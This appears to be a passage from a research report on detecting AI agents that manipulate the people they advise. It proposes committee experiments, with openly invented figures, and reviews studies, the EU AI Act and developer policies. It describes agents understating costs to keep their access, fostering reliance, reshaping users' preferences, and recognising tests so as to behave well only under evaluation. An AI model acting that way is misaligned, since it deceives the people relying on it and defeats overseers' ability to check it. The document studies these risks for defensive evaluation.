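Participants' own impressions would not have revealed that Gemini was arguing for one side in the policy task. They rated whether it had given them a balanced and objective perspective, and the average was above the midpoint in both conditions: 3.7 out of 5 when Gemini had a covert goal, and 3.5 when it also had instructions to manipulate.

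Adding an honest adviser to the experiment would be easy and well worth doing. But the researchers knew which version had the covert goal because they had written it, whereas the committee has to infer what its agent is trying to achieve from what the agent does.

That inference is impossible as long as everyone's aims favour the same outcome. Suppose the project is going well and the members want to finish it. An honest agent reports the true cost and recommends renewal. An agent that cares only about its access does the same, because an accurate report will win the vote. After three years of such quarters, the committee would have twelve accurate reports and no evidence about which agent it had. It would learn something only from a quarter in which an accurate report would make the agent lose its access.

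A patient manipulator might accept a small loss to gain trust. It could admit to a minor overspend in March so that people believe it when it lies about a major one in December. The informative cases are those where the agent would lose a lot by being honest, but researchers can't responsibly create the most extreme of these, because they would have to give an untrusted agent something worth lying for.

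### A test for the committee

Within those limits, researchers could improve considerably on existing evaluations. They could recruit several hundred small committees and give each a project with accounts prepared in advance. Before meeting the agent, each member would privately record whether they cared more about finishing the project or saving money, and how much they would pay to finish it.

The researchers would then vary two things at random. One is whether renewal would serve the aims the members had recorded. The other is whether the agent is reporting on its own access or on an unrelated program that it has no reason to protect. With invented figures, the number of reports out of 100 that recommend renewal might look like this:

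| Whose access is at stake | Renewal serves the members | Ending access serves the members |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 95 | 40 |
| An unrelated program's | 95 | 10 |

The ten wrong recommendations about the unrelated program are ordinary mistakes. The agent makes 30 more wrong recommendations when its own access is at stake, and that increase is the evidence of self-interest. As expected, the column where aims agree provides no such evidence.

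The comparison would miss an agent whose goal was something other than access. For example, an agent whose goal was to finish every project might recommend renewal 40 times in both rows. The researchers would also need to test other conflicts, such as between the members' interests and the agent's approval ratings, or between a good rival product and one sold by the agent's developer.

To score the reports, an accountant who hasn't seen them should first list what a fair report would contain, so that leaving out next month's price rise counts against the agent even if everything it wrote was true. Some committees should also get their report from an adviser with nothing to gain, to supply the comparison that the Google DeepMind study lacked.

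After the vote, every committee would learn what its adviser had known, what it had left out and what it stood to gain. The members would then vote again by secret ballot. If the adviser had used its report to engineer their consent, many should change their votes.

People can resist manipulation better when it is pointed out to them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that flagged manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's objective. One participant in a pilot described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

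However, both groups in that experiment talked to a manipulative AI, so it can't show whether the same warnings would have turned people against honest advice. The committees with the disinterested adviser must therefore receive a disclosure too, in the same neutral form. If renewals fell by 30 points after disclosure about the agent and by 25 after disclosure about the disinterested adviser, general suspicion would explain most of the 30-point fall. Some committees should also vote again without any disclosure, because people sometimes change their minds overnight.

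A second vote will miss members who stick to their decision out of pride, though a secret ballot helps. It will also miss reliance, which disclosure doesn't undo.

The last part of the test therefore removes the agent for a month, starting on a date it doesn't know in advance. A competent replacement takes over for the month, and a final vote follows. Researchers would time the staff's work during the month to see whether it takes longer than the same work did before the agent arrived. A month may be too short for staff to relearn old skills, so some of the difficulty would be temporary. And if the agent could guess the date, it might write good notes just before its removal.

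Different kinds of agent should produce roughly these results:

| What the agent does | Reports when honesty would cost it access | Second vote, after disclosure | Final vote, after a month without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises honestly | Accurate | Little change | Depends on how useful it was |
| Lies to keep its access | Understate the cost | Fewer renewals | Renewals stay low |
| Fosters reliance | May be accurate | Little change | Fewer renewals if the replacement copes, more if missing notes defeat it |
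| Changes what members want | May be accurate | Little change | Little change |
| Recognises the test | Accurate | Little change | Depends on how useful it was |

An agent that changes what members want is hard to tell from an honest one here. Random assignment helps a little, because if committees with the agent come to value the project much more than those with the disinterested adviser, the agent probably caused the difference. But it might have done so by pointing out real benefits that the other adviser overlooked, and someone would have to read the conversations to judge whether it did.

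### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests, undermines all these designs. An agent that behaves well only because it has recognised the test would look just like an honest one. Suspiciously tidy accounts at a fictional company might be enough to reveal the test. This concern is one side of the disagreement about whether models newer than Mythos 5 had really improved.

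Passing a test is much weaker evidence of honesty if a manipulator might recognise the test. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is a manipulator, and the agent then reports honestly in ten tests where honesty would cost it access. An honest agent would always pass. A manipulator that can't recognise tests, and lies half the time, would pass all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so the committee could lower its estimate to about 0.01%. But if there is a 20% chance that a manipulator would recognise every test of this kind, the estimate falls only to about 2%, and another thousand similar tests would barely change it, because a manipulator that recognises them would pass those too.

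Researchers have tried to measure whether models behave differently under evaluation by telling them whether a conversation is a test or real use. *cui bono chatgpt 4o shows non deceptive strategic persuasion*, a forum post, adapts the test by Kowal and colleagues to twenty scenarios about AI safety research. It measures how often GPT-4o steers users towards pro-AI choices that are worse for safety, with some prompts describing an evaluation and others real use. The author expected more steering in real use and would have counted the increase as deceptive. GPT-4o did steer users, but the post didn't find that increase. This is mildly reassuring about an old model, but a model told that a conversation is real won't necessarily behave as if it were.

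The 2026 tests by Kowal and colleagues raise a similar question, because their standard prompt includes a sentence announcing a research study on persuasion. When they removed that sentence, along with a line urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro still argued for the most harmful statements 75% of the time, down from about 90%. The announcement therefore can't explain most of the model's behaviour, but the test can't show how much each removal contributed to the drop.

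A model that recognises a test can behave worse as well as better. It might lie freely to people it believes are fictional, as the agent in AISI's hacking exercise may have done. Bad behaviour in a test, like good behaviour, is therefore imperfect evidence of how a model would act in real use. Even so, a committee would be unwise to rely on its agent always being able to distinguish a test from real use.

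The best remedy is probably to test agents during real work. Conflicts arise naturally in quarters when the project is going badly and the agent's access is really at stake. An outside accountant could check the agent's report in those quarters before the vote takes effect. If the agent can't tell which reports the accountant will check, it has a reason to make all of them accurate. This method gives fewer cases than an experiment and no neat comparison group, but there is no fictional company for the agent to recognise as fake.

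### What laws and companies require

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit certain vulnerabilities. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only where these practices cause or are likely to cause "significant harm".

The law improved on its draft in some respects. The legal scholar Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the draft for concentrating on subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to see. She argued that systems that find and exploit weaknesses in how a particular person makes decisions are a greater danger. The draft also protected only groups defined by age or disability. The final text covers manipulative and deceptive techniques generally, and adds social or economic situation as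 a ground of vulnerability. It still ties vulnerability to a short list of circumstances, so an agent that exploited a committee member's habit of never reading past the first page would not be exploiting a listed vulnerability.

The harm threshold excludes much of what this report calls engineered consent. If the agent's false report led the members to waste a modest sum, their consent would be defective, but the harm might be too small for Article 5. One sensible reason for a high threshold is that a ban on all manipulation would cover a lot of ordinary advertising. But a high threshold also means researchers can't ethically test for the manipulation that the law prohibits. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes because deliberately causing participants significant harm would be indefensible. They add that harms too small to matter to one person can be large across a society.

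The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and covers what developers do before and after releasing a model. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models should always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the code also defines manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. A developer that follows it has to assess the risk of manipulation, but would not have to include an honest adviser in the assessment as a comparison.

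The leading developers have taken different approaches. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities call for extra precautions. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. An agent that quietly got one committee to renew it would fall far short of the threshold.

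OpenAI had done the opposite in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework, the capabilities for which it sets thresholds and commits to safeguards. It said it would deal with persuasion through other means, such as limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse. These measures restrain customers but don't address a model that misleads its own user without being asked to.

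Written rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. Kowal and colleagues (2025) found that the persuasive messages they collected from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models plainly broke those companies' policies.

Developers publish some test results in the model cards or system cards that accompany new models, and these results can be hard to interpret. In the report that accompanied Gemini 3 Pro, Google stated that the model used manipulative tactics more often than earlier models, but that it had seen no evidence of greater efficacy. Kowal and colleagues object in their 2026 update that the odds of a participant switching sides had on average more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the margins of error were so wide that even this increase didn't count as significant. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model is more persuasive.

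They are right that the result gives little reassurance, although margins that wide also make the apparent doubling weak evidence. The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues can't confirm or rule out the doubling, because it tested only the newer model. A card would be more useful to a committee if it stated how much less accurate a model's advice becomes when accuracy would be to the model's disadvantage, how many cases that figure is based on, and whether the model showed signs of detecting the test.
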